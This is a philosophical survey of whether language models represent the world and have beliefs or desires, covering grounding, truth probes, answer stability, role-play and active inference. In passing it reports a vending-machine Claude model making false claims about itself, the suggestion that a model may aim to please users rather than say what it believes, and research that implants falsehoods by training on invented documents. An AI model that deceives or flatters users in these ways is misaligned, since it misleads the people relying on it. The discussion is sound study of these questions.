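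Bender and colleagues coined the phrase "stochastic parrots" in 2021 for systems that reproduce statistical patterns in language without understanding them. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest interpreting the stochastic parrots objection through the teleosemantic theory, which ties what a state represents to its function. Interpreted this way, the objection is hard to dismiss. A toad's prey-detecting cells respond to patterns of light, but their function is to detect flies, because snapping at the right pattern fed a toad only if a fly was there. Pretraining, by contrast, compares a language model's predictions only with the next token. If a text wrongly gives Marby's latitude as 60, a model that predicts the correct value, 50, has a higher loss than one that predicts 60. It is therefore unclear how pretraining could give any state the function of tracking latitude.

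### Models that organisms test by acting

Some researchers who think brains contain generative models doubt that generative AI understands anything. In *Generating meaning*, Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues (2024) argue that an organism's model is tied to its body and surroundings because the organism uses it to stay alive. The model has to predict what the organism will sense as a result of its actions, so each action tests the model. Generative AI learns passive models without this test, which they consider essential to genuine understanding.

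Acting on the world can reveal facts that observation alone does not, as with the council's order to open the village shop. A visitor to Marby could discover the encyclopedia's error by measuring the height of the midday sun, but a language model can't do anything comparable during pretraining.

In *Shared worlds, shared minds*, Pezzulo, Parr and Friston (2025) apply the argument to robots and other embodied AI. They point out that even seeing involves action, because animals move their eyes to get new sensations, whereas a model in training cannot choose what to read or ignore. They say developers could keep training systems on ever larger collections of human data, let systems learn by acting on their surroundings, or let them learn together with people and other AIs. A system without a body can also learn by acting. For example, a digital sports coach could learn which advice works from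 athletes' later results. Systems that learn only from human data may never get beyond what people know and can express. But Pezzulo, Parr and Friston also allow that a large and varied enough dataset might cover every relevant situation, which would make acting unnecessary.

Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, call training passive if someone other than the learner selects the data. They also object to the order in which current systems learn. A child handles objects before learning the word "fragile", so the word attaches to an existing model of the world. Developers of many robot models instead start with a language model and add vision and movement to it.

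Their discussion of navigation is closer to the latitude example. Grid cells in a rat's brain fire at regularly spaced positions as it moves around. Organised activity in these cells can come before any experience of navigation, and the rat's movements then align it with the surroundings. A language model starts without such organised activity and never moves. Yet Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues say that active and passive learning might converge on similar representations of some domains, such as space. If that is right, the objection has to concern what the resulting map is about or how the system corrects it, rather than the map's structure.

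A model can also be about the world without copying the world's variables. Pezzulo, D'Amato and colleagues (2023), in *Neural representation in active inference*, stress that the hidden states in an organism's model need not resemble anything outside it. For example, a person's brain might predict sensations by assuming that the person is writing a sentence, although electrical and mechanical forces in the muscles produce the movements. Similarly, a language model could be encoding places even if it does so in an unfamiliar way.

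Passive learning doesn't by itself restrict content to the data either. A reader who has never been to Marby, and never will, can come to believe from the encyclopedia that it lies at 60 degrees north. A belief about what the encyclopedia contains would be true, but the reader's belief is false, so it must be about the town's latitude. Anyone who claims that language models represent the world has to explain why the models' states should be like the reader's belief.

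### Five kinds of grounding

Coelho Mollo and Millière find that researchers use "grounding" for at least five different relations. The examples in the table apply their distinctions to latitude.

| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and a thing in the world | The direction and the actual latitudes of towns |
| Sensorimotor | A word and sensations or movements | "North" and the sight of a low winter sun |
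| Relational | A word and other words | "North" and its opposite, "south" |
| Communicative | One speaker's understanding and another's | Two hikers agreeing to use true north, not magnetic north |
| Epistemic | A word and a store of facts | "Marby" and its entry in a database |

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding solves the problem, because the other four kinds of grounding connect representations to further representations without explaining how any of them comes to be about the world. They therefore consider the usual demand that AI have senses misguided. They imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do from birth, and a network that learns to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. The network would connect "north" with cold winds and low suns, but it would still only be predicting recordings. If learning from human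 records prevents a text model's states from being about the world, it should also prevent this network's states from being about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière think the recordings would contain much more information about the world than text does, but that this is a difference of degree.

The final version of their paper, published in 2026, gives two conditions for referential grounding. A state must have a suitable causal and informational relation to something in the world, and a history of selection must have given the state the function of carrying this information.

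The first condition is the easier one to meet. Surveyors measured the latitudes of towns, mapmakers and encyclopedias recorded them, other writers copied the numbers or described the weather, and a language model learned from the resulting text. A long chain like this is often enough for people to think about something. Most of us, for example, have never been near enriched uranium and have only read or heard about it. Goldstein and Levinstein add that the thing a state represents need not cause the state. A fall in air pressure causes both a barometer's reading and the storm that follows, and the reading can represent the storm. According to *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), such information could survive in text because people leave traces in the relations between words when they refer to things, and training can turn these traces into stable numerical relations.

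However, the latitude direction also carries information about neighbouring words, and its causal chain to them is shorter. The first condition doesn't determine whether the direction is about latitude or neighbouring words, so that depends on what training selected it for.

### What training selects for

Coelho Mollo and Millière's clearest example of suitable selection is the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. People rate the model's answers partly for truthfulness, which depends on the world, so states that help the model give true answers persist because of the information they carry. A rater who checks Marby's latitude in the encyclopedia will still reward the wrong answer, but a state can keep its function despite such failures. Prey animals' alarm states are about predators, even though the animals often flee when no predator is there. The harder problem is that a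 latitude direction may already exist after pretraining. Showing that later training gave it a new function would require evidence that the training strengthened or preserved it because it leads to true answers.

Goldstein and Levinstein's replies to the stochastic-parrot objection apply to pretraining. They point out that people also learn from statistical patterns, that language models have acquired abilities nobody specifically trained, such as learning a task from a few examples, and that researchers have found structured states inside them. A sceptic can accept all this and still hold that the structure concerns words. Goldstein and Levinstein's most relevant reply is that representing the world can be a way to predict text, as some understanding of physics would help a model predict a physics textbook. The octopus could also form hypotheses about what produces the messages, as scientists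 do about things too small to see, though Goldstein and Levinstein are unsure whether this would amount to representing the catapult.

The Marby example shows when this reply works. If the only texts about the town were copies of the encyclopedia entry, a model would have no reason to encode anything but 60. But other texts might mention sunset times, crops or the drive to a neighbouring town. The longest day lasts a little over 16 hours at 50 degrees north and almost 19 at 60. A value of 50 would help predict all these texts, and the model could learn the encyclopedia's number as an exception. A single direction can help with many otherwise unrelated texts because the real latitude affected all of them. To explain why training kept the direction, we would then have to mention the latitude as well as the words. This seems to be the best argument that pretraining can produce states about the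 world.

The argument works only where texts reflect several effects of the same fact, which may be why the probes found no convincing street map of New York. Researchers could test it on places whose published coordinates are wrong. If the direction followed the published number even when many other texts implied the correct one, the sceptic's interpretation would be more plausible. The direction might also represent something in between, such as how northern a place seems in what people write about it. In a 2026 Brains Blog post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a model's contents may be partly or wholly "alien", meaning that they don't match human concepts.

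Other philosophers reject the solution. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but maintains that the vector grounding problem remains unsolved. A commenter on the blog post objected that engineers also tune simple controllers until they behave successfully, which raises the thermostat problem again. Another commenter argued that no causal relation, however complicated, could amount to meaning. No change to a model's training could answer this objection, and anyone who accepts it must also explain how physical processes in a brain come to mean anything.

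### Images, tools and training on outcomes

Goldstein and Levinstein call the objection that language models lack senses fragile, because the same type of network can process both pictures and text, and many current systems do. A photograph of long midday shadows is evidence of latitude even if no one has described it in words. But a model trained on images could still represent only patterns of pixels. For example, if every photograph of Marby had the caption "60 degrees north", the caption-matching network CLIP would have to learn that pairing to do well in training. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that CLIP is a worse candidate for referential grounding than a text-only chatbot trained to be truthful.

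Tools help if they return something other than human text. A web search for Marby may only find the encyclopedia's error, while a GPS receiver in the town would give the right answer. A model that reads the receiver can correct its answer without changing its weights, so the correction alone does not give the latitude direction a new function. But Coelho Mollo and Millière think a prompt with worked examples can temporarily set a task whose success depends on the world.

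Training on the outcomes of actions makes a larger difference. In SayCan, a 2022 system, a language model divided instructions such as "bring me an apple" into steps for a robot. The robot's successes and failures never changed the language model, so Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the robot's body did nothing to ground it. They contrast SayCan with an agent that Hill and colleagues trained in a virtual room in 2020. The agent looked at an unfamiliar object, received its name, such as "dax", and later earned a reward for picking up the right object when told to. Training kept the states that connected the name with the object, so Coelho Mollo and Millière have little doubt that the agent's representations of such names refer to objects in its virtual world.

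In their 2026 post they find something similar in robot models such as Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π series, which learn from images, language, the robot's posture and records of its movements. They argue that at least some of these models' states persist because those states help the robot choose actions that have the intended effect. But Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues describe the training of these vision-language-action models as mostly passive, because people select most of the data and any interactive stage is usually much shorter. Both descriptions can be accurate. A robot that learns only to copy recorded movements is in the same position as the network trained on recordings from implants. If its weights also change according to whether it drops the cup, then the cup itself affects what it learns.

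Suppose an agent plans drone deliveries and earns a reward only when the parcel arrives. If it uses a latitude of 60 for Marby, the drone will fly about 1,100 kilometres too far north, so training will favour 50, whatever the encyclopedia contains. The agent now succeeds or fails according to where the town is, which answers the part of the objection about the training signal coming only from data, but only for the states that affect the outcome. A robot that learns to pick up cups gets no correction to its latitude direction, so it may have some states that are clearly about cups and others whose content is as disputed as before. In an agent that combines a language model with a memory and tools, the corrected latitude might even be in a stored note. The content might then belong to the larger system and not to the language model, as Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest.

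Training on outcomes answers only part of the passive-model objection. The drone agent still does not choose what to learn about, and its developers define its measure of success. Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues contrast this with organisms, which have needs from the beginning and explore partly out of curiosity. This difference may matter for whether the agent wants anything, but the agent can be wrong about where Marby is without having needs of its own.

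## Whether representations in a generative model amount to beliefs

Whether a delivery agent that is wrong about the location of the town of Marby has a false belief depends on what belief requires beyond representation. Under the third premise, a representation is a belief if it guides behaviour in the right way. Whether a weather forecasting model has beliefs, for example, depends heavily on what "in the right way" means.

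Suppose a generative weather model uses today's measurements to produce 50 possible weather maps for tomorrow. Rain falls on the town of Marby in 35 of them, so the forecast is a 70 per cent chance of rain. Researchers find activations that track a band of rain moving towards the town, and when they erase these activations, the rain disappears from the maps. The activations stand for something in the atmosphere, can misrepresent it, and affect whether the maps show rain. The model therefore represents the coming rain, but few people would say that it believes anything.

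### Three senses of "belief"

The process and the observations determine a statistical belief state, such as the probabilities of the two coins, so it can exist without anyone holding an opinion. It is the same whether a person, a spreadsheet or a transformer calculates it.

A representation that something is the case can be correct or incorrect. The weather model's representation of a rain band near Marby is incorrect if there is no rain band there. A forecast of a 70 per cent chance of rain, by contrast, is neither correct nor incorrect about a single day. Only a long series of forecasts can show whether it rains on about 70 per cent of the days with that forecast.

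A belief in the everyday sense represents how things are and guides reasoning and action. Someone who believes that it will rain tomorrow packs an umbrella, says so when asked, expects the cricket match to be cancelled, and changes their mind if the forecast changes. The transformers that Shai and colleagues studied had belief states in their activations, but they only predicted letters, so the shared name is the only basis for concluding that they had beliefs in the everyday sense.

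### What a representation needs in order to be a belief

On representational accounts, a belief is an internal state that represents something and plays the right role in the system. Goldstein and Levinstein associate this view with Fodor and Dretske, and note that even on Fodor's version, beliefs generally can't be separated from desires. A representation of rain can produce a decision only by combining with other states, such as a wish to stay dry and the information that umbrellas keep rain off. The weather model has no such states to combine with its representation.

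On dispositional accounts, to believe that it will rain is to be disposed to act, speak and infer as if it will. The weather model does not meet this condition either, because it only produces maps, which people then act on.

The case is harder if the weather model controls a garden sprinkler, which stays off whenever more than half of the maps show rain. The representation then guides an action that serves a purpose. List defines beliefs as representations of what things are like, and that definition alone would cover even the model without the sprinkler. But the definition is part of his account of goal-directed agents, and he asks whether we have good explanatory reasons to treat a system as such an agent. We have hardly any for the sprinkler, because the 50 per cent rule already explains everything it does.

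*Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) discusses a similar case, a chess computer whose moves people can predict by assuming that it wants to win and has beliefs about how to do so. The paper says that these "beliefs" concern only chess and can't be used in reasoning about anything else, while a language model has belief-like states about almost everything people can put into words, and can combine them. The sprinkler's forecast is just as limited as the chess computer's "beliefs", since it can't affect a decision about umbrellas.

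The paper accepts that this makes belief a matter of degree. It suggests rating a state on several scales, such as how it responds to evidence, how freely it combines with other states in inference, and how much feeling it involves. Human beliefs also vary on these scales. People with Capgras delusion insist that an impostor has replaced a close relative, but they often don't work out who did it or why. Some philosophers place such delusions halfway between belief and imagination.

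### Four standards for a belief-like representation

Economists can measure how strongly a person believes something, such as that it will rain, by asking for its probability x and paying 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it rains and 1 − x² dollars if it doesn't. Someone who thinks rain is 70 per cent likely expects to earn the most, 79 cents, by answering 0.7, compared with 75 cents for answering 0.5 and 70 cents for answering 1, so the payments reward honesty. But as Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, a language model can't receive money, and nobody knows whether it would care about it.

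Researchers can, however, read and alter everything inside the model. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking for an internal representation of truth, meaning that the model marks sentences as true or false and uses the marks to determine its output. This is more specific than representing rain, which the weather model does without any general way to mark a claim as true.

They set four standards, which a representation can meet to varying degrees. Accuracy requires the representation to be mostly right about things the model should know, because true beliefs are supposed to help explain the model's success. Interpreters of an unknown language similarly start with sentences about whether it is raining before trying ones about monetary policy. However, other properties, such as "easy to verify online" or "accepted by most Westerners", would fit any set of settled facts nearly as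 well as truth does.

Coherence requires the representation to respect logic and probability, and to give the same result for sentences with the same meaning. Requiring only that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1 doesn't distinguish truth from falsehood. If a model gives a statement 0.9 and its negation 0.1, swapping the two numbers satisfies the rule equally well. Rules for combinations of statements can rule out this swap. Suppose A has probability 0.9, B has 0.8, and "A and B" has 0.72. Subtracting each from 1 gives 0.1, 0.2 and 0.28, which can't all be right because "A and B" can't be more probable than A or B alone. Even so, a representation of what most Westerners accept, rather than what is true, could come close to meeting the coherence requirement.

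Uniformity requires one method of reading the representation to work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein call this standard pragmatic because it is meant to let researchers discover what a model believes in areas where they don't know the answer. They accept that a model might track the truth in different ways for different subjects and so have beliefs in some sense. Failing on uniformity is therefore weaker evidence against belief than failing on the other three standards.

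To meet the use condition, a model must rely on the representation as it would on a belief. In one imagined test, the model advises a person who is about to walk out into the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Researchers alter the model's internal representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" to make it closer to false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was using the representation to reason about what to do. Real tests have mostly been narrower. Marks and Tegmark asked models whether a statement was true and altered the activations to see whether the answer changed. This tests what the model says about a claim, but not how it would use the claim to decide what to do.

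### Truth directions and where they fail

Early probes for truth each relied on a single standard, such as accuracy or coherence. A 2023 probe by Azaria and Mitchell, trained only for accuracy, did well on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France". When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences containing "not", its accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent; guessing would score about 50. Some training on other negated sentences didn't fix this. A method by Burns and colleagues that relied on coherence also failed on negated sentences.

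Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found where in the network this problem arises. They trained a separate linear probe for each of the 32 layers of a Llama model, using statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". They scored each probe by how often it ranked a true statement above a false one, so 0.5 is chance and 0 means the probe ranked every false statement above every true one. From the fourth layer on, the probes were nearly perfect on statements like those in training. But in layers 4 to 10 they scored close to 0 on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia".

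A probe would behave this way if it detected whether the city and the country belong together, which gives the right answer for plain statements and the wrong one for negated statements. In the middle layers the failure disappeared, and a direction that marks truth with or without "not" became dominant. The probes on the early layers had apparently detected information that goes into the model's judgment before that judgment was complete. This fits *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), which proposed that failures on negation depend more on the language model than on the probe. According to Poulis and colleagues, that study found that truth directions carried over well to simple logical variations but less well to harder question-answering tests.

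Even in the later layers, probes trained on simple facts did much worse on statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on a two-city version scored only 0.57 on the five-city version, though one trained on five cities reached 0.82. The model therefore contained some information about whether the five-city statements were true, but the two-city probe couldn't detect it. Asking "Is the following correct?" before the statement also changed the directions considerably. Poulis and colleagues tested only models with 2 to 9 billion weights, and their linear probes could have missed truth represented in a more complicated form.

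Comparisons of numbers show a similar weakness. Garg reports that researchers took published probes trained on statements that one number is larger than another and tested them on statements that one is smaller. The probe for a 13-billion-weight model was right only 7 per cent of the time, and the one for a 70-billion-weight model 55 per cent. A classifier that saw only the wording was always wrong, as would be expected from answering "true" whenever the first number is bigger. But the probes trained on both kinds of statement also worked on Spanish translations, so they had evidently found something more general.

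Both results make sense if models have several truth directions. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that models have both general and domain-specific directions, and that altering the domain-specific ones changes a model's output more effectively. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), a study of fourteen small models, also starts from the finding that models represent truth along more than one direction. This is awkward for Herrmann and Levinstein's standards, because the representation that best meets the uniformity standard is then not the one that best meets the use standard. A general direction found by a probe might be only a mixture of domain-specific ones. In that case, the models would track truth in many domains without having the single representation of truth that the standards were meant to find.

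### Whether the answers stay the same

Dispositional accounts place less weight on directions and more on whether the model's answers are consistent. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 13 language models factual and mathematical questions in several wordings. They checked that the wordings were equivalent and removed all randomness from the models' choice of words. They graded each answer as correct, incorrect or, for factual questions, not attempted, then compared the grade for the original wording with the most common grade across all wordings.

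Rewording the questions barely changed overall accuracy, but it changed the results on many individual questions. GPT-4.1 was right on 38.3 per cent of a set of obscure factual questions in the original wording, and on 38.4 per cent by majority across wordings. But the two results differed for 13.9 per cent of these questions, compared with only 3.1 per cent of school mathematics problems. Larger models and models that reasoned at length before answering were more consistent. The newest models in the study date from 2025, so current ones may well be more consistent still.

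We would expect some of this instability from a system with ordinary beliefs. A person who has no idea who won a minor prize in 1983 may guess differently when asked again, which shows only that they have no belief about who won. Faghih and colleagues suggest that the models often have the knowledge but fail to retrieve it, since they frequently get at least one wording right. But a model that guesses repeatedly will also be right sometimes. When Faghih and colleagues had models rephrase a question before answering, one small model mostly just guessed more. Its correct answers rose from 2.7 to 4 per cent, while its wrong answers rose from 48 to 76 per cent because it declined to answer less often.

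Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, measured stability from the inside. A model might be equally confident that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway, but also find it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. Its view about Oslo is then more fragile. They define the stability of a belief P as

γ(P) = (number of statements x for which Pr(P | x) stays above a threshold) / (number of statements x)

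where x ranges over all the other statements in the test that the model doesn't reject. If there are 20 of these and P stays above the threshold given 17 of them, γ is 0.85. To estimate Pr(P | x), they probed the model's activations for the sentence "Given x, P".

Across 12 models, stability was highest for the locations of cities, typically 0.88, and lower for medical facts and word definitions. The probabilities were close to coherent, and changing them by 0.015 to 0.062, depending on the subject, was typically enough to make them fully so. Dies and colleagues then repeatedly challenged the models in conversation. Among beliefs that were initially equally probable, the less stable ones moved more in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. Something in the activations therefore predicts how firmly a model will stick to a claim, which links the states that representationalists look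 for with the behaviour that dispositionalists look for. But Dies and colleagues count a statement as a belief whenever the probe classifies it as true, so their results can't establish that "belief" is the right word.

Goldstein and Levinstein discuss the philosopher Grace Helton's argument that a state is a belief only if its owner can revise it in response to strong counter-evidence. A language model's weights normally stay fixed after training, which seems to rule out revision. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that the model still learns from its prompt. Its activations could then be occurrent beliefs, which a person has while thinking about something, even if its weights don't hold dispositional beliefs, which a person keeps while asleep.

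Changing a model's weights can also change what it treats as true, though not always in the way evidence changes a person's mind. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes training models on invented documents that present a falsehood as fact. The training worked best when the documents stated the falsehood directly and agreed with one another. The apparent credibility of their sources made little difference, whereas a careful reader would trust a reference book over an anonymous post.

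Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, warn against treating poor performance as evidence that a system has no mind. Small children give irrelevant answers and make things up, yet nobody doubts that they have beliefs. The warning is fair for mistakes, since only something with beliefs can have false ones. Instability is a different problem. If a system's answer to a question depends on trivial details of wording, it is unclear which belief we should attribute to it.

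Goldstein and Levinstein call instability "potentially the most serious threat" to the view that language models have beliefs and desires. They offer two replies. Each conversation might involve a separate agent, so the chess player in one conversation and the poet in another would be different agents. Or the model might have one stable aim, such as pleasing the user, and say different things because it doesn't always say what it believes. The first reply works better for different tasks, such as chess and poetry, than for paraphrases. If a model gives different dates for the same battle depending on whether it is asked "when" or "in what year" it happened, it seems odd to attribute the answers to two agents. If the second reply is right, the model's words are poor evidence of its beliefs, which increases the need for a working probe.

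They find the evidence inconclusive. They expect the question to be easier for representationalists, because researchers can examine a model's internal states completely. But they add that states that don't guide behaviour stably across prompts may not count as beliefs on a representational account either.

### Whose belief it is

Even if a model's answers were perfectly stable, they wouldn't show whether the model believes them or is imitating a writer who does. A generative model of text learns from writers who disagree, and has to be able to continue all of their texts. It can write as a flat-earther or as an astronomer, though no one believes both of their accounts of the Earth's shape.

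Suppose 2 per cent of the writers in the training data are flat-earthers. When asked about the shape of the Earth, flat-earthers write "flat" 90 per cent of the time, and other writers do so 1 per cent of the time. With no other information, a well-trained model gives "flat" a probability of about 3 per cent. Now suppose the text begins with a sentence which flat-earthers are 40 times as likely as other people to write. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the writer is a flat-earther rises to 45 per cent, and the probability of "flat" to about 41 per cent. Both probabilities of "flat" combine a belief state about who is writing with predictions of what each kind of person would write. Neither measures how strongly the model believes that the Earth is flat, since the opening sentence gave it information only about the writer.

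In 2023, the computer scientist Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed thinking of chatbots as playing roles. As *Three frameworks for AI mentality* explains their view, we can use words such as "believes" and "wants" to predict what the character will say, as we do with characters in a novel, without supposing that the system literally has these states. Shanahan and colleagues are cautious about what lies behind the character, but on a stronger version of the view, there are no beliefs there at all.

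Role-play explains some strange behaviour well. When Anthropic had a Claude model run a vending machine in its offices, the model said that it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie, although it had no body. Attributing this belief to the model itself would explain nothing else it did, whereas a human shopkeeper is an easy character for it to play.

*Three frameworks for AI mentality* objects that role-play normally requires a performer with real beliefs. An actor can play a frightened man because the actor knows what frightened people do and intends to imitate them. If nothing behind a chatbot has beliefs, something else has to explain why treating it as a believer predicts its behaviour so well. A defender of the role-play view could answer that training on text written by millions of real believers explains it. According to the paper, this answer suits models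 that have only been pretrained, which switch easily between voices, but is less convincing for chatbots that keep one personality, look things up, take in new information and work with other agents.

The objection shows that something must carry the information the character relies on, but not that whatever carries it has beliefs. The weather model can simulate a storm convincingly without producing any rain, but a program that simulates someone adding two numbers really does find their sum. If belief consists in using information to reason and act, as dispositionalists and many representationalists hold, then a sufficiently complete simulation of a believer is more like the addition program than the weather model, because it too would be doing what it simulates.

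Alternatively, the model itself may have beliefs, separate from those of its characters. To write a convincing flat-earther, it may need to encode that the Earth is round, since the character has to explain away photographs from space. Truth directions offer a way to test this. If the model's activations marked "the Earth is flat" as false even while it wrote in the flat-earther's voice, they would be good candidates for the model's own belief. The evidence so far is mixed. Poulis and colleagues cite a study in which truth probes sometimes disagreed with models' outputs, and another in which adding a premise to the text could change whether a probe classified a statement as true. The second result suggests that some truth directions track what is true according to the text so far, which could change with the character.

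Another possibility is that beliefs belong to the trained character. Developers train a chatbot to answer as one helpful and honest assistant, and this assistant says that the Earth is round in almost any conversation. If it also plans a flight route on that basis and corrects a user who disagrees, it has many of the dispositions of someone who believes the Earth is round. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* takes a similar position, treating such systems as minimal agents that may have beliefs and desires, but probably not pains or emotions, which depend more on how a body and brain work. On this view, if the same chatbot plays a flat-earther for one conversation, that character would have at most a brief and shallow version of a belief.

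### Novel reference

Some researchers deny that language models are believers at all. The psychologist Alison Gopnik compares them to libraries and printing presses, technologies that pass on what people have written. Lederman and Mahowald call the view that models are only such technologies "bibliotechnism" in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024). A library can contain the writings of a flat-earther and an astronomer without believing either, so this view easily handles the question of whose belief a model's representation would be.

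Bibliotechnism compares language models to libraries, but language models produce new sentences and libraries don't. Lederman and Mahowald defend the view against this obvious difficulty, starting with a simple program that strings words together according to how often they follow one another in existing text. They argue that the program's sentences can be meaningful because the texts it draws on are, and then extend the argument to modern language models.

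New names for new things are harder for bibliotechnism to explain. Suppose a chatbot analyses Marby's rainfall records, finds an unexplained run of wet Tuesdays, calls it "the Haddock effect" and uses this name in the rest of its report. No earlier text used the name for this pattern, so the name can't have inherited its reference. When a person coins a name, we normally explain its reference by what they meant to name. A bibliotechnist could say that the description in the report determines the reference, or that readers determine it when they start using the name. Lederman and Mahowald argue that such additions complicate bibliotechnism so much that it explains models' behaviour less well than the hypothesis that models have beliefs, desires and intentions.

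Their conclusion depends on interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them is the best way to explain its behaviour. Anyone with some confidence in that view should count novel reference as evidence that language models have beliefs, but the evidence may be weak. Suppose someone gives interpretationism a 40 per cent chance of being true. They think novel reference raises the probability that models have beliefs from 50 to 70 per cent if interpretationism is true, and leaves it at 10 per cent if interpretationism is false. Novel reference then raises their overall probability from 26 to 34 per cent.

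## Whether a system that predicts can have desires

Under Lederman and Mahowald's hypothesis, language models have desires as well as beliefs. Desires are harder to find than beliefs in a system that learned to predict, because the two relate to the world differently. If a kitchen is cold, someone who believes it is warm is mistaken and should reconsider, but someone who wants it to be warm is not mistaken and may light the stove.

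Philosophers distinguish beliefs from desires by their direction of fit. A belief should change to match the world, while a desire moves someone to change the world to match it. Pretraining seems to give a language model only belief-like states, because when the model predicts a token badly, training adjusts the weights and leaves the text as it is.

When a program generates text, it picks each token from the model's predictions and so makes the text match them, which seems to reverse this relationship. But a pretrained model does nothing to bring the text back when it departs from those predictions. If it is writing a story about a heatwave and the user inserts a line about snow, it predicts what usually follows snow, whereas a system that wanted the heatwave would steer the story back to hot weather.

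### Desires as predictions

Active inference, the theory that people act to make their predictions come true, implies that a predictor can have desires, because it treats a preference as a prior expectation about what will happen. Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, quote supporters of the theory who define desired outcomes as those "that an agent believes, a priori, it will obtain". On this view, a hungry rat presses a lever because it expects to press it, and it expects to press it because it expects not to be hungry later.

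The theory also has to explain why the rat acts instead of concluding that it will stay hungry. The explanation relies on precision, which is the weight the brain gives a prediction relative to sensory evidence. If the evidence has more weight, the brain revises the prediction. Otherwise, the brain keeps the prediction and the body acts to remove the mismatch. When a person reaches for a mug, for example, the brain gives a high weight to the prediction that the hand is already holding it, and reflexes move the hand until the prediction is true.

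A small example shows how such an agent chooses. It expects to feel warm with probability 0.9 and cold with probability 0.1. If it stays in its present room, it will feel cold with probability 0.8. If it moves next door, it will feel warm with probability 0.8. We can score each action by the average logarithm of the expectation it would fulfil:

score = P(warm | action) × ln 0.9 + P(cold | action) × ln 0.1

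Since ln 0.9 is about −0.105 and ln 0.1 about −2.303, the scores are

staying: 0.2 × (−0.105) + 0.8 × (−2.303) = −1.86

moving: 0.8 × (−0.105) + 0.2 × (−2.303) = −0.54

Moving has the higher score, so the agent moves. An economist could describe the same agent without mentioning expectations, by giving warmth a utility of −0.105 and cold a utility of −2.303. The calculation and the ranking would be the same. We can also turn any utilities for a list of outcomes into expectations, by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentiated values. We therefore can't tell from the agent's choice between the rooms whether 0.9 is a prediction or a measure of how much the agent likes warmth.

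The score above leaves out the value of information. The full theory also favours actions whose results will resolve the agent's uncertainty, which can change the ranking. Suppose a third room is certain to be warm. It has the best score, −0.11. But if the agent can learn the temperature next door only by going there, the visit resolves 0.50 units of uncertainty, which raises the total for moving next door to −0.04. The warm room resolves none, so its total stays at −0.11. The agent would then choose the riskier room next door, because constant warmth doesn't match its expectation of occasional cold. An agent that only maximised the economist's utilities would choose the warm room.

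The example also contains two kinds of probability. The agent forecasts that it will probably be cold if it stays, but it "expects" to be warm whatever it does. After a month of cold days, a good forecaster would lower the 0.9 probability of warmth, and this agent would then have less reason to move. If the agent keeps the 0.9 however often it is cold, the number has the direction of fit of a desire, even if we call it an expectation.

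### Whether one kind of state can do both jobs

Yon and colleagues argue that explanations of behaviour need states that track what is probable and separate states that track what is valuable. Their main objection is that a prediction firm enough to cause action is too firm to respond to the facts, because giving more weight, or precision, to a prediction means giving less to the evidence against it. A single state can't represent both that my hand is at my side and that I would like it to be on the mug. The theory therefore has to assume that people partly stop perceiving their own movements until they have finished them. But people who watch their hand while reaching for an object can correct the movement if something disturbs it halfway.

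Yon and colleagues also describe cases where people's motivation doesn't match their expectations. People with a drug addiction can expect a drug to be unrewarding and still feel a strong compulsion to take it. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder feel urges to do things that they believe will have no effect. Yon and colleagues accept that a theory with only predictions might unify psychology with the rest of science, since any living thing, even a birch tree, behaves as though it had a predictive model of its surroundings. But they think this generality isn't worth having if it hides the difference between what a person expects and what the person wants.

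Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022) disagree that active inference has lost this difference, and argue that its models of decision-making include desires. The agent with the cold room shows why this is plausible. It stores its forecast and its preference separately, so it can forecast cold accurately while its preference for warmth stays at 0.9, and it doesn't have to ignore the evidence to act. The objection about precision is much stronger against models of movement, in which one prediction both describes the hand and moves it. Yon and colleagues had themselves suggested that models which look further ahead could restore the distinction, but said theorists had not yet taken that step.

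If Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer are right, active inference represents desires in the same mathematical form as ordinary predictions but uses them differently, so it does not reduce desires to predictions. Containing probabilities is not enough to give a purely predictive system a desire. Some of those probabilities would also have to stay fixed while the system acted to fulfil them.

### Goals as detailed models

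*On Goal-Models* (Ngo, 2026) borrows from predictive processing but focuses less on how an agent scores its options. It proposes that a goal-model is the same kind of thing as a world-model, except that it represents how someone wants the world to be. Both can generate observations and actions, and Ngo sees the difference as mainly one of emphasis.

Ngo contrasts goal-models with utility functions, which are "global but shallow". A utility function gives every possible world a number, usually based on simple features such as how much people consume. A goal-model is "local but deep". An architect who wants to build a great cathedral has a detailed sense of how its parts should fit together, and can tell which changes would bring the building closer to the ideal. But the architect might be unable to say how much worse a different cathedral would be, or which gamble between two cathedrals to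 accept. The agent in the cold room, by contrast, can rank any gamble between warmth and cold but doesn't know what a comfortable room looks like.

Someone far from a goal can't reach it just by correcting their course. A school student who hopes to run a large company, for example, first has to choose between plans. Ngo suggests that such choices come from a further process of correction, in which people keep their lives consistent with an identity such as "I'm successful". Ngo calls the proposal inchoate and admits to not knowing what a world-model is.

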